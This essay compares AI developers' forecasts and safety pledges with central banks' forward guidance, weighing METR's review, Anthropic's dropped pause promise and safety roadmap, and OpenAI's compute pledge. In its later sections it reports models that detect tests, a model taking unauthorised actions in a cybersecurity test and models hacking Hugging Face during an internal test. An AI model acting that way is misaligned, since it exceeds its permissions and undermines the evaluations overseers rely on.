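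The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. On a simple reading, this means AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. For late 2025, METR thought other factors played a larger role, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest.

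Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, calculated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, a year of doubled progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 81 instead of the usual 9. The 9 comes from a factor of 3 for compute and another 3 for better methods. If compute still contributes 3, better methods must contribute 27, which is 3³, so they must advance three times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times.

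Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute does not grow any faster, then:

speed of better methods = √(speed of labour)

Labour must therefore speed up by a factor of four to nine, the square of two to three. Cotra raised this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

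The agreement between ten and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. The staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure is sensitive to the assumption of equal weights. If labour counted for a third instead of a half, the square would become a cube and the range would run from eight to 27. Anthropic had already faced similar doubts about a survey in which staff reported becoming four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question had been, how long people had spent answering it and what Anthropic as an institution believed. Without those details, a survey average is mainly evidence that the staff are impressed.

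### What the redactions hide

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence to avoid helping its rivals. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

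In one branch of communication theory, speakers can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, so readers can learn from silence. If readers fear a high acceleration, a company with a low figure will publish it. Readers then assume that the silent companies have higher figures, so the lowest of those publishes too, and eventually only the company with the highest figure stays silent. This inference fails when a company has another good reason for silence. Anthropic has one, because its rivals could use the details, so readers can't infer much from its redactions in either direction.

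METR's summary partly fills the gap. METR's staff saw the evidence, kept control of their conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered. But METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access, as Bot Mutiny notes. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

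The terms of a review affect what readers can infer from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if a developer can veto publication, the public might never hear of a review that went badly.

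### The case that developers are sincere

The argument so far assumes that developers forecast strategically, but their staff may simply be reporting what they believe. The best evidence for this is that outsiders who were given access to internal data moved toward the companies' view. Mowshowitz argues that people at the companies had been saying loudly for some time that their private information pointed to rapid progress. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, but after eleven weeks with the data, most of them estimated it at a factor of about two. If the companies had been inventing their urgency, access should have lowered the team's estimate.

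Developers also publish forecasts that are awkward for them. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) gave a chance of at least 60% that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He called this a reluctant view and doubted that society was ready. He based the forecast on public information, so readers can examine his argument without trusting him, but they learn little from it about what Anthropic knows privately. In August, the company raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

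A sincere forecast can still be wrong. People who expect AI to advance quickly are probably more likely to join a company that builds it, and they then work among colleagues who agree. But readers can correct for sincere error more easily than for deliberate distortion. If a forecaster honestly expects everything a year too early, readers can learn to add a year, and the forecaster will not respond by making its dates even earlier.

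Anthropic's record fits neither account perfectly. Its two Risk Reports leaned towards reassurance, while its chief executive's forecasts about code and powerful AI predicted faster progress than occurred. Shared optimism about the pace of AI should have biased all of these in the same direction, so the difference looks more like a response to different audiences. It could also come from different standards of evidence, since a formal report has to rest on what the company can document, while an executive answering a question on stage can guess.

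## When is a forecast also a promise?

A forecast of one's own behaviour becomes a promise when the speaker names an action, says when it will act, and stands to lose something by doing otherwise. Few published statements are that clear. Central banks have several times issued forecasts that the public mistook for promises, and the banks suffered for it when the forecasts turned out wrong.

### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

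In August 2011 the Federal Reserve said that economic conditions were likely to warrant exceptionally low interest rates "at least through mid-2013". In January 2012 it moved the date to late 2014. The Fed might have been predicting a weak economy, in which it would keep rates low as it always did, or promising to keep them low even if the economy recovered sooner.

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) named the two readings in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and the bank's likely policy but leaves the bank free to do something else. Odyssean guidance commits the bank, and is named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. A central bank has no equivalent restraint, so it has to rely on its reputation to back the commitment.

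To tell the two apart in the data, Campbell and colleagues looked at how private forecasters reacted. Suppose the Fed unexpectedly signals higher rates. If forecasters think it has simply decided to be stricter, they should expect more unemployment and less inflation. If they think it has seen a stronger economy coming, they should expect the opposite.

Campbell and colleagues measured the surprise in each Fed statement by that day's change in the prices of interest rate futures, which are bets on future rates. They compared these surprises with the revisions that about 50 forecasters made in a monthly survey. Between 1994 and mid-2007, when a statement raised the rate expected a year ahead by one percentage point, forecasters cut their unemployment forecasts for the next three quarters by 0.16 to 0.19 points. They evidently took the statements as news about the economy, so the guidance was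 at least partly Delphic.

The evidence is weak, because the surprises explained only a few per cent of the forecast revisions and the results for 2007 to 2011 were too imprecise to be conclusive. In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017) later attributed the forecasters' puzzling reactions entirely to Delphic guidance. But much of the movement in futures prices remained unexplained, so some of the Fed's guidance may still have been Odyssean.

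The 2012 study also estimated the rule by which the Fed usually set its rate, given inflation and unemployment. Between 1996 and 2007, investors' expectations for a year ahead typically differed from that rule by only about 0.09 points. When the Fed departed from the rule, the public learned of roughly 80% of the departure at least a quarter in advance. Clearly, the Fed could communicate its plans. But a bank that follows a rule out of habit produces the same data as one that has committed to it, except when the bank would prefer to do something else.

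### Why a good plan becomes unattractive

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why a government might abandon a plan even if nothing unexpected happens. One example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Suppose society bears no cost if the plain is left empty, a cost of 4 if houses are built and protected by levees, and a cost of 10 if they are built and left unprotected.

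The government's best plan is to announce that it will never build levees. If people believe this, they build elsewhere and the cost is 0. But once there are houses on the flood plain, levees cost 4 and leaving the houses unprotected costs 10, so the government builds the levees. People foresee this and build on the flood plain, and society pays 4. This is time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later. A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem.

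Central banks face a version of this problem in a deep slump. A central bank may want its policy rate to be well below zero, but people would then hold cash instead of bank deposits. It can still make longer loans cheaper by changing what people expect. The interest rate on a two-year loan is roughly the average of the one-year rates lenders expect, so if they expect 0% this year and 3% next year, it is about 1.5%. If the central bank convinces them it will keep its rate at 0% next year too, the two-year rate falls to about 0%, and people borrow and spend more now.

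By next year the economy may have recovered, and a rate of 0% would then cause too much inflation. The bank would prefer to raise the rate to 3%. Paul Krugman made this argument about Japan in 1998, and Gauti Eggertsson and Michael Woodford developed it in 2003. These invented costs show the bank's difficulty:

| What the bank does | Cost of the slump now | Cost of inflation later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
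| Makes no promise | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Makes a promise that people believe, and keeps it | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Makes a promise that people believe, and breaks it | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Makes a promise that nobody believes | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Keeping the promise is better than never making one. But by next year the slump will be over whatever the bank does, and the bank will then do better by 2 if it breaks the promise. People who expect this will not believe the promise, so the total stays at 10. The bank can reduce the total to 7 only if breaking its word would hurt it by more than 2, perhaps because nobody would believe it in the next slump.

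An AI developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model has the same problem. It gains the trust of regulators and customers when it makes the promise, but keeping it requires a sacrifice later.

### What an announcement adds

If a central bank keeps its word to protect its reputation, it is not obvious why it needs to announce anything. Bassetto (2019), in *Forward Guidance*, modeled a central bank and the public dealing with each other repeatedly. The bank can send any message it likes, and no message limits what it can do afterwards. Bassetto proved that if the bank knows nothing the public does not, announcements make no difference to what the two sides can achieve, because the bank's reputation can rest directly on its actions. Many central banks, for example, became known for keeping inflation low without ever announcing a target.

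Announcements can help when the central bank has private information, but the best kind depends on what the bank knows. If it knows something about the economy, it should usually publish that, because households can use it for many purposes and the bank's planned interest rate may summarize it poorly. Forward guidance is most useful when the private information concerns the bank's own preferences or beliefs, such as which economic model it trusts, because most people care about those only to predict what the bank will do.

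In one of Bassetto's numerical examples, the bank privately knows which of three inflation rates it is aiming for. A patient bank, which cares a lot about its future reputation, can credibly announce the exact rate. A less patient bank can credibly announce only a range, and a very impatient one can't credibly announce anything. This resembles the cheap talk model, in which a more biased speaker has fewer usable messages.

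Duarte (2019), in *Comment on "Forward guidance"*, replied that it remains unclear when a bank should use forward guidance instead of being generally transparent. The model also assumes that the public learns the bank's private information one period later and can then check whether the bank behaved as it should have. This simplification is reasonable for central banks but often fails for AI developers, who may never publish the test results behind a decision. Without that later check, a developer risks less of its reputation with each statement.

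On the other hand, developers have no goal as definite as an inflation target, so outsiders can learn more from a developer's statement of its plans than from a central bank's.

### Britain in 2013

On 7 August 2013 the Bank of England announced that its rate-setting committee "intends not to raise" its policy rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The guidance would lapse early if any of three "knockouts" occurred:

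- the committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months
- the public's expectations of medium-term inflation were no longer stable enough
- the Bank's financial stability committee found that low rates posed a serious threat which regulators could not contain by other means

In the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), the Monetary Policy Committee called 7% unemployment a threshold and not a trigger. If unemployment fell to 7%, the committee would reconsider the interest rate but not necessarily raise it. The committee also tied its guidance to the economy instead of the calendar because it wanted people to understand how it would respond to events.

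People still took a date from the forecast. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* judged that unemployment was as likely to reach 7% before the end of the forecast period as after it. The economist Costas Milas put that date at the third quarter of 2016. But almost half a million more people found work in about six months, and the Bank's *Inflation Report February 2014* put unemployment at 7.1%. According to its *Inflation Report May 2014*, unemployment fell below 7% in February and the guidance "ceased to apply". This was about two and a half years earlier than forecast.

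Yet the Bank did as it had said it would, and did not raise the rate before unemployment reached 7%. It did not raise it immediately afterwards either, because it thought the economy still had room to grow. Because the Bank never wanted to break this promise, the episode shows little about whether it would have kept an inconvenient one.

The Bank's original guidance used the word "intends", but within a few months people were describing it more firmly. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, wrote in *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013) that the Bank "will not consider raising" the rate until unemployment reached 7%, though it went on to describe the knockouts. In September 2014 the Bank's own governor, Mark Carney, told Parliament in his *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* (2014) that the Monetary Policy Committee had "committed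 not even to consider" an increase.

Professional forecasters seem to have understood the guidance better and treated 7% unemployment as a threshold. The Bank of England's *Minutes January 2014* report that forecasters in a Reuters survey had brought forward when they expected unemployment to reach 7%, but had not changed when they expected the first rate increase.

The conditions may have made the guidance less powerful. Market interest rates rose in the weeks after the announcement, although the Bank wanted to prevent a premature rise. The Bank of England's *Minutes September 2013* attribute part of the rise to higher American rates and good economic news, but also suggest that investors may have found the knockout conditions stricter than they expected.

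The harm to the Bank was mostly embarrassment. The Independent's *Mark Carney switches forward guidance rules* reported that Carney had been "forced to overhaul" a flagship policy after six months. In its new, vaguer guidance, the Bank said that rate increases would be gradual and that the rate would settle well below its old average of 5%. In June 2014 the MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend" for giving mixed hints about when rates would rise, according to the BBC's *MP likens Bank of England to 'unreliable boyfriend'*. The unemployment forecast alone therefore doesn't explain his remark.

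### Australia from 2020 to 2022

Australia's central bank did put a date in its guidance. In November 2020 it said it would not raise its interest rate until actual inflation was "sustainably within" its target range of 2 to 3%, and that it did not expect to do so for at least three years. In February 2021 it said it did not expect the conditions for an increase to be met "until 2024 at the earliest". In July it said that in its "central scenario" they would not be met before 2024.

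The bank had also backed the date with money. Since March 2020 it had been holding down the interest rate on three-year government bonds, and from late 2020 its target rate applied to a bond maturing in April 2024. Dropping 2024 from its guidance would have made that target hard to believe. In November 2021, after unexpectedly high inflation pushed the bond's interest rate above the target, the bank abandoned it. The bank raised its policy rate in May 2022, 20 months before the start of 2024.

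According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* (2022), the bank had concluded by then that its inflation condition was met. It therefore kept to the condition but missed the date, which was what the public mostly remembered. When a journalist asked the governor, Philip Lowe, in February 2021 about a "pledge" of three or four years, he answered, "I haven't pledged anything." Many people still concluded in 2022 that the bank had broken a promise, even though financial markets had started to doubt the date long before.

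According to the review, the bank's board considered describing the uncertainty more fully but worried that this would "muddy" its message and make the policy less effective. It said nothing publicly about what it would do if the economy recovered faster than expected. Any forecaster who wants to influence people faces the temptation to leave out qualifications that would make a forecast more accurate but less persuasive.

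The condition also caused trouble. The bank explained that "sustainably" meant wages would probably have to grow by more than 3% a year, and many commentators decided that it now had a wage target. Some thought the bank raised rates too late because it was waiting for wage data. The review concludes that a simpler condition, based on inflation alone, would have been better.

The bank acknowledged "considerable reputational damage". *The curious case of RBA forward guidance* (2022), from the Australian think tank CEDA, says the episode strengthened calls for an independent review of the bank. Borrowers were also affected, because an unusually large share of Australian mortgages have variable rates. The bank now prefers short-term guidance without dates, though it has not ruled out stronger guidance in another emergency.

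A commitment with a date need not cause this much trouble if the date is close. In March 2020 New Zealand's central bank committed to keep its rate at 0.25% for at least a year, and it later switched to guidance based on economic conditions. Anyone could check whether the bank kept that commitment, and the bank did not have to forecast the economy three years ahead to make it.

### The United States in 2020

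In September 2020 the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep its rate near zero until the labour market had reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed that moderately for some time. The statement gave no date, but the median dot in the Fed's mid-2020 dot plot implied no increase until after 2022. By early 2021 the median implied no increase until after 2023.

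Inflation then rose well above 2%. By December 2021 the Fed considered the inflation condition met and was waiting only for the employment condition. It first raised its rate in March 2022, almost two years earlier than its officials' projections of early 2021 had implied.

The Fed therefore stuck to its conditions after they became uncomfortable, which the Bank of England never had to do. But this may have made inflation worse. The Australian review notes that observers have questioned whether such guidance delayed central banks' responses to inflation, and cites the Fed governor Michelle Bowman on the American case. Energy prices and supply problems also pushed inflation up, so it is hard to say how much difference an earlier rate increase would have made.

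The British guidance had a better exit condition, because an inflation forecast of 2.5% would have ended it regardless of unemployment. The Fed said only that it would adjust its policy if risks emerged that could impede its goals. A promise without a clear exit condition is more impressive, but it can oblige the speaker to do something harmful.

### Five tests of a promise

These episodes suggest five things to look for in any statement about the speaker's future conduct: a condition, an action, a date, a judge of whether the condition has been met, and a consequence if the speaker breaks its word. The table applies them to the central banks' guidance and to three statements Anthropic currently publishes. It covers only the statements' wording, not whether Anthropic will act on them.

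| Statement | Condition | Action | Date | Judge | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2013 | Unemployment at 7%, with three knockouts | No rate increase before then | None | Official statistics for unemployment, the Bank for the knockouts | Reputation |
| Reserve Bank of Australia, 2021 | Inflation "sustainably" at 2 to 3% | No rate increase before then | 2024 at the earliest, as a forecast | The bank | Reputation |
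| Federal Reserve, 2020 | Maximum employment, and inflation at 2% and rising | Rate near zero until then | None, though the dots implied one | The Fed | Reputation |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2020 | None | Rate stays at 0.25% | At least a year | Anyone | Reputation |
| Anthropic: automating large research teams is "plausible, as soon as early 2027" | None | None | Early 2027, loosely | Nobody named | None |
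| Anthropic: an in-house method for finding jailbreaks that matches its bug bounty | None | Build the method | January 2027 | Anthropic | Some reputation, but these goals are "not hard commitments" |
| Anthropic: duties if AI research doubles in pace | Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" the doubling, largely because of AI | Security projects, detailed logging, a Risk Report with external review | Once the condition is met | Anthropic | Reputation, since the policy is voluntary |

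The statement about early 2027 is purely Delphic, meaning a forecast without a promise, because it doesn't include anything Anthropic will do. OpenAI's goal of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 is more definite, because OpenAI could fail to meet it, but the goal covers only what a system will be able to do, not how the company will behave once the system exists.

The jailbreak goal is harder to classify. It includes an action, a date and a standard of comparison, which is more detail than most forecasts include. But Anthropic calls such goals "not hard commitments", so readers are meant to treat this one as a plan. That disclaimer may protect Anthropic less than it expects. Australians heard a promise despite Lowe's denial, and "January 2027" is easier to remember than the "moderate confidence" attached to it.

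The rule about the pace of AI research comes closest to Odyssean guidance. It specifies what Anthropic will do and when the duties begin, and they could become inconvenient just when the company is making its fastest progress. The rule's main weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether AI research has doubled in pace, whereas official statistics showed when British unemployment had reached 7%. Well-informed people can disagree about whether the pace has doubled, as the dispute over the company's August Risk Report showed.

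The words "or expect" make it matter even more who judges whether the condition is met. In late 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia and the Federal Reserve did the opposite, tying their conditions to actual inflation instead of forecasts. That made the conditions easier to check and slower to trigger, which suited banks that wanted people to believe rates would stay low. A safety rule should trigger before the danger arrives, so it makes sense for it to include expectations. But outsiders cannot observe what a company expects. If Anthropic expected a doubling and didn't say so, outsiders would have no published figure to show that it had broken its word.

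## Have developers kept to what they said about safety?

AI developers have met most of the small safety goals they set themselves, but two of their biggest promises did not last. OpenAI reportedly never provided the computing power it pledged to safety research in 2023, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before that promise ever required it to. Yet both companies paused some training in 2026, after their models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems.

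A developer can make three kinds of statement about safety. It can rate the risk from its present models and the next few, for example as "very low". It can publish a plan listing the work on safeguards it means to finish, usually by a set date. Or it can promise to stop training or hold back a model in certain circumstances. A plan can be checked on its date and a promise when the circumstances arise, but there may never be a time when a rating can be checked.

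### Why risk ratings are hard to score

In its first safety framework, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. Such events are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence of who rated the risk correctly. Suppose one company puts the yearly chance at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. After a year without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the second company's estimate by only 1.01 to 1 (0.9999 ÷ 0.99). It would take about 70 such years for the ratio to reach 2 to 1.

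Developers therefore test for smaller failures that they can count. If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect record is the solution to:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a model passes 3,000 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

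The formula also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual. If it detects 2,700 of the 3,000 trials and never fails in those, only the other 300 provide evidence about its normal behaviour, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. Anthropic conceded part of this problem in version 3.0 of its policy, writing that it could make no guarantees about a technology that may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

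A model can also do harm because it wrongly believes it is in a test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model had kept believing it was in a simulation, even after it saw evidence that it was connected to the live internet. A test in a sealed environment might have recorded the same behaviour as harmless.

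### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. It also committed 20% of the compute it had secured so far to this work.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its share never came close to 20%. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI published no figures, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

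The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share as the company grew. If OpenAI's supply tripled every year, the same amount would be 20% of the total in 2023, about 7% in 2024 and about 2% in 2025. OpenAI didn't say how it would spread the compute over the four years, so it could have left most of it to the end and still claimed to be on schedule.

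The research goal is not due until July 2027, and OpenAI still does alignment research in other teams. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published three years into the four-year timeline, describes keeping increasingly capable systems aligned as a challenge the whole field still has to address.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023. Its first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one below, and committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could safeguard them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a public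 commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic also forecast that the ASL-3 requirements would be difficult and might start to matter "in the next year or two". It put ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025, 20 months later. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy motivated it to build better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. At ASL-3, the promise seems to have worked as intended, and Anthropic never had to pause.

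In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of its first safety policy. These included finishing one round of tests three days late, replacing a test of autonomy without updating the policy, and running other tests without some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

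The fourth shortfall is the most interesting for judging forecasts, because part of the promise assumed a forecasting ability that Anthropic turned out not to have. The policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous, even if its effective scale grew sixfold in the meantime. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, because it could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead. It relied on rough predictions instead.

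Anthropic had also committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It published higher capability thresholds in March 2025, two months before it put ASL-3 safeguards in place, but Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards. In May, the month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, removed the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who set out to steal a model.

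### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause, mainly because of competition. Anthropic wrote that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Anthropic's other reasons were largely admissions that its expectations in 2023 had been wrong. It had hoped that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that this could persuade governments and rivals to act. But Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies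 finish.

Anthropic had also expected more help from governments. Some safeguards that its old policy implied for later models may be impossible for one company to build. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report concluding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Under the new policy, Anthropic commits on its own only to fairly modest measures, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. Williams and Freund explain that the company will adopt stronger ones only if its competitors do too or if it has a clear lead, so any promise to hold back now depends on what other companies do. In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but this adds nothing to the promise because any company can do that.

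Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that binding commitments are a mistake when nobody knows enough to choose them well, because a company may end up bound to something that does little for safety. He agreed that the biggest change was the "move away from implied unilateral commitments" (quoted by Williams and Freund), and the argument came to centre on the word "implied".

### Did Anthropic break its word?

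In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make future cooperation harder, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments. He collects evidence that the company's staff had presented the policy as binding. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalled that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, the image that gave Odyssean guidance its name. When one critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

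Anthropic can point out that the policy always allowed for revision and had an escape clause. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second extended the clause to any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But as Mowshowitz notes, both clauses let Anthropic cross a threshold after a rival, whereas under version 3.0 it could cross first.

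The critics mostly didn't want Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also thought the company should be held to account for having made it. Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the change at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred that the company be honest about that rather than have a commitment it would not follow.

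Anthropic withdrew the promise before the circumstances that called for a pause had, by its own assessment, arisen. On the evidence, then, it did not train a model it had promised not to train. But people had already taken jobs at the company or defended it partly because of the promise, and they could not undo those decisions.

Either time inconsistency or an honest forecasting error could explain this withdrawal. Sam Bowman of Anthropic wrote that the company "misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Outsiders have little way of knowing which explanation is right, and both may be.

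Hubinger once thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would force Anthropic to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

In the Roadmap, Anthropic replaced the old promise with "public goals". This table gives their status in late November 2026, in Anthropic's own assessment:

| Goal | Target date | Status |
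|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met by 8 July |
| First phase of a mock-up of AI development under extreme security | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
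| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Match the bug bounty at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate cyberattacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with items added in October |
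| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Propose how governments could target the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |

Anthropic counts six of the seven goals that have ended as met, and it retired the other. That is a good record, especially compared with its chief executive's bold capability forecasts from 2025. But the company chose goals it thought it could reach, and two of the six were a report and a decision about which projects to start. The deadline for the most demanding security goal is still more than half a year away.

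The jailbreak goal is the most impressive success, because Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it and finished almost three months early. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the people in its bug bounties, using eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, and that it took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

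This result covers only part of the original goal, which included both chemical and biological weapons, because the comparison used only the biological classifiers. Even if the 24 comparisons had been independent, a record without a loss would still allow a true loss rate of about 12%, by the same 3/n rule, and they were not independent because they reused the same eight questions. The goal also concerned a method of attack rather than a level of protection, so meeting it gives Anthropic a better way to find weaknesses in its safeguards but does not show that fewer weaknesses remain.

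The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Anthropic had been highly confident about most of its planned alignment assessments, but only moderately confident about the parts that used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The interpretability work went better than the rest. It now features in all of the company's recent reports on new models, but Anthropic admits that it tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended.

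Anthropic also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Stopping may be a sensible use of staff time, but the check could have found nothing because the data were clean or because the check was weak, and Anthropic published too little about it for outsiders to judge.

Some goals changed. In February Anthropic gave itself 90 days after a relevant internal change to update the public constitution. Since July the 90 days have started only when the company deploys a model trained on the new text. Anthropic presents this as a clarification, but it makes the deadline later.

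When Anthropic moved the deadline for the security mock-up in May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years. By October it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future, although it had done little on the matching physical security. If the two statements refer to similar systems, Anthropic had been too pessimistic about its own security work.

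Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. Each time it has changed a goal, it has cited better uses for its staff or doubts about the goal itself, never inability. The archive of old wording makes the changes easy to find, and the reasons are plausible, but a company that could not meet a goal could give the same ones.

Anthropic also reached a capability threshold before the target date for a safeguard tied to it. It had expected to meet most of the goals by early 2027, the earliest date it gave for automating large research teams. But on 10 November 2026 it declared that its threshold for AI-accelerated research had been met. Its policy calls for central records of all critical AI development at that threshold, and the target date for those records was still seven weeks away. The policy gives no deadline that would make this a breach.

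### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has made fewer promises with deadlines. It published its first safety framework in May 2024 and aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025. Google and other companies also signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including one to be open with the public about how they manage severe risks.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental version. It published the model card, the document that summarises a model's safety tests, about three weeks later. That August, according to TIME, sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. Part of the disagreement was over whether an "experimental" model that anyone could use counted as a release, and a promise to publish before or at release is hard to check if the company can decide what counts as one.

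The threshold warnings that Anthropic and OpenAI issued in 2025 all came true within about three months, but one from Google DeepMind did not. After tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning, the company said that a revised model might reach its first critical level for cyberattacks within a few months, and that it was speeding up its safeguards. In November 2025 it judged that its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, was still below that level. The warning was hedged, so it was not wrong, and preparing early was probably worthwhile anyway.

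### The pauses of 2026

According to Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Karnofsky thought in February that no company was willing to slow down and that this would not change until there was a crisis. Something like a crisis came in July, when OpenAI models in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A second warning came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had critical abilities in cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). On 18 August the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and gave no date for restarting it.

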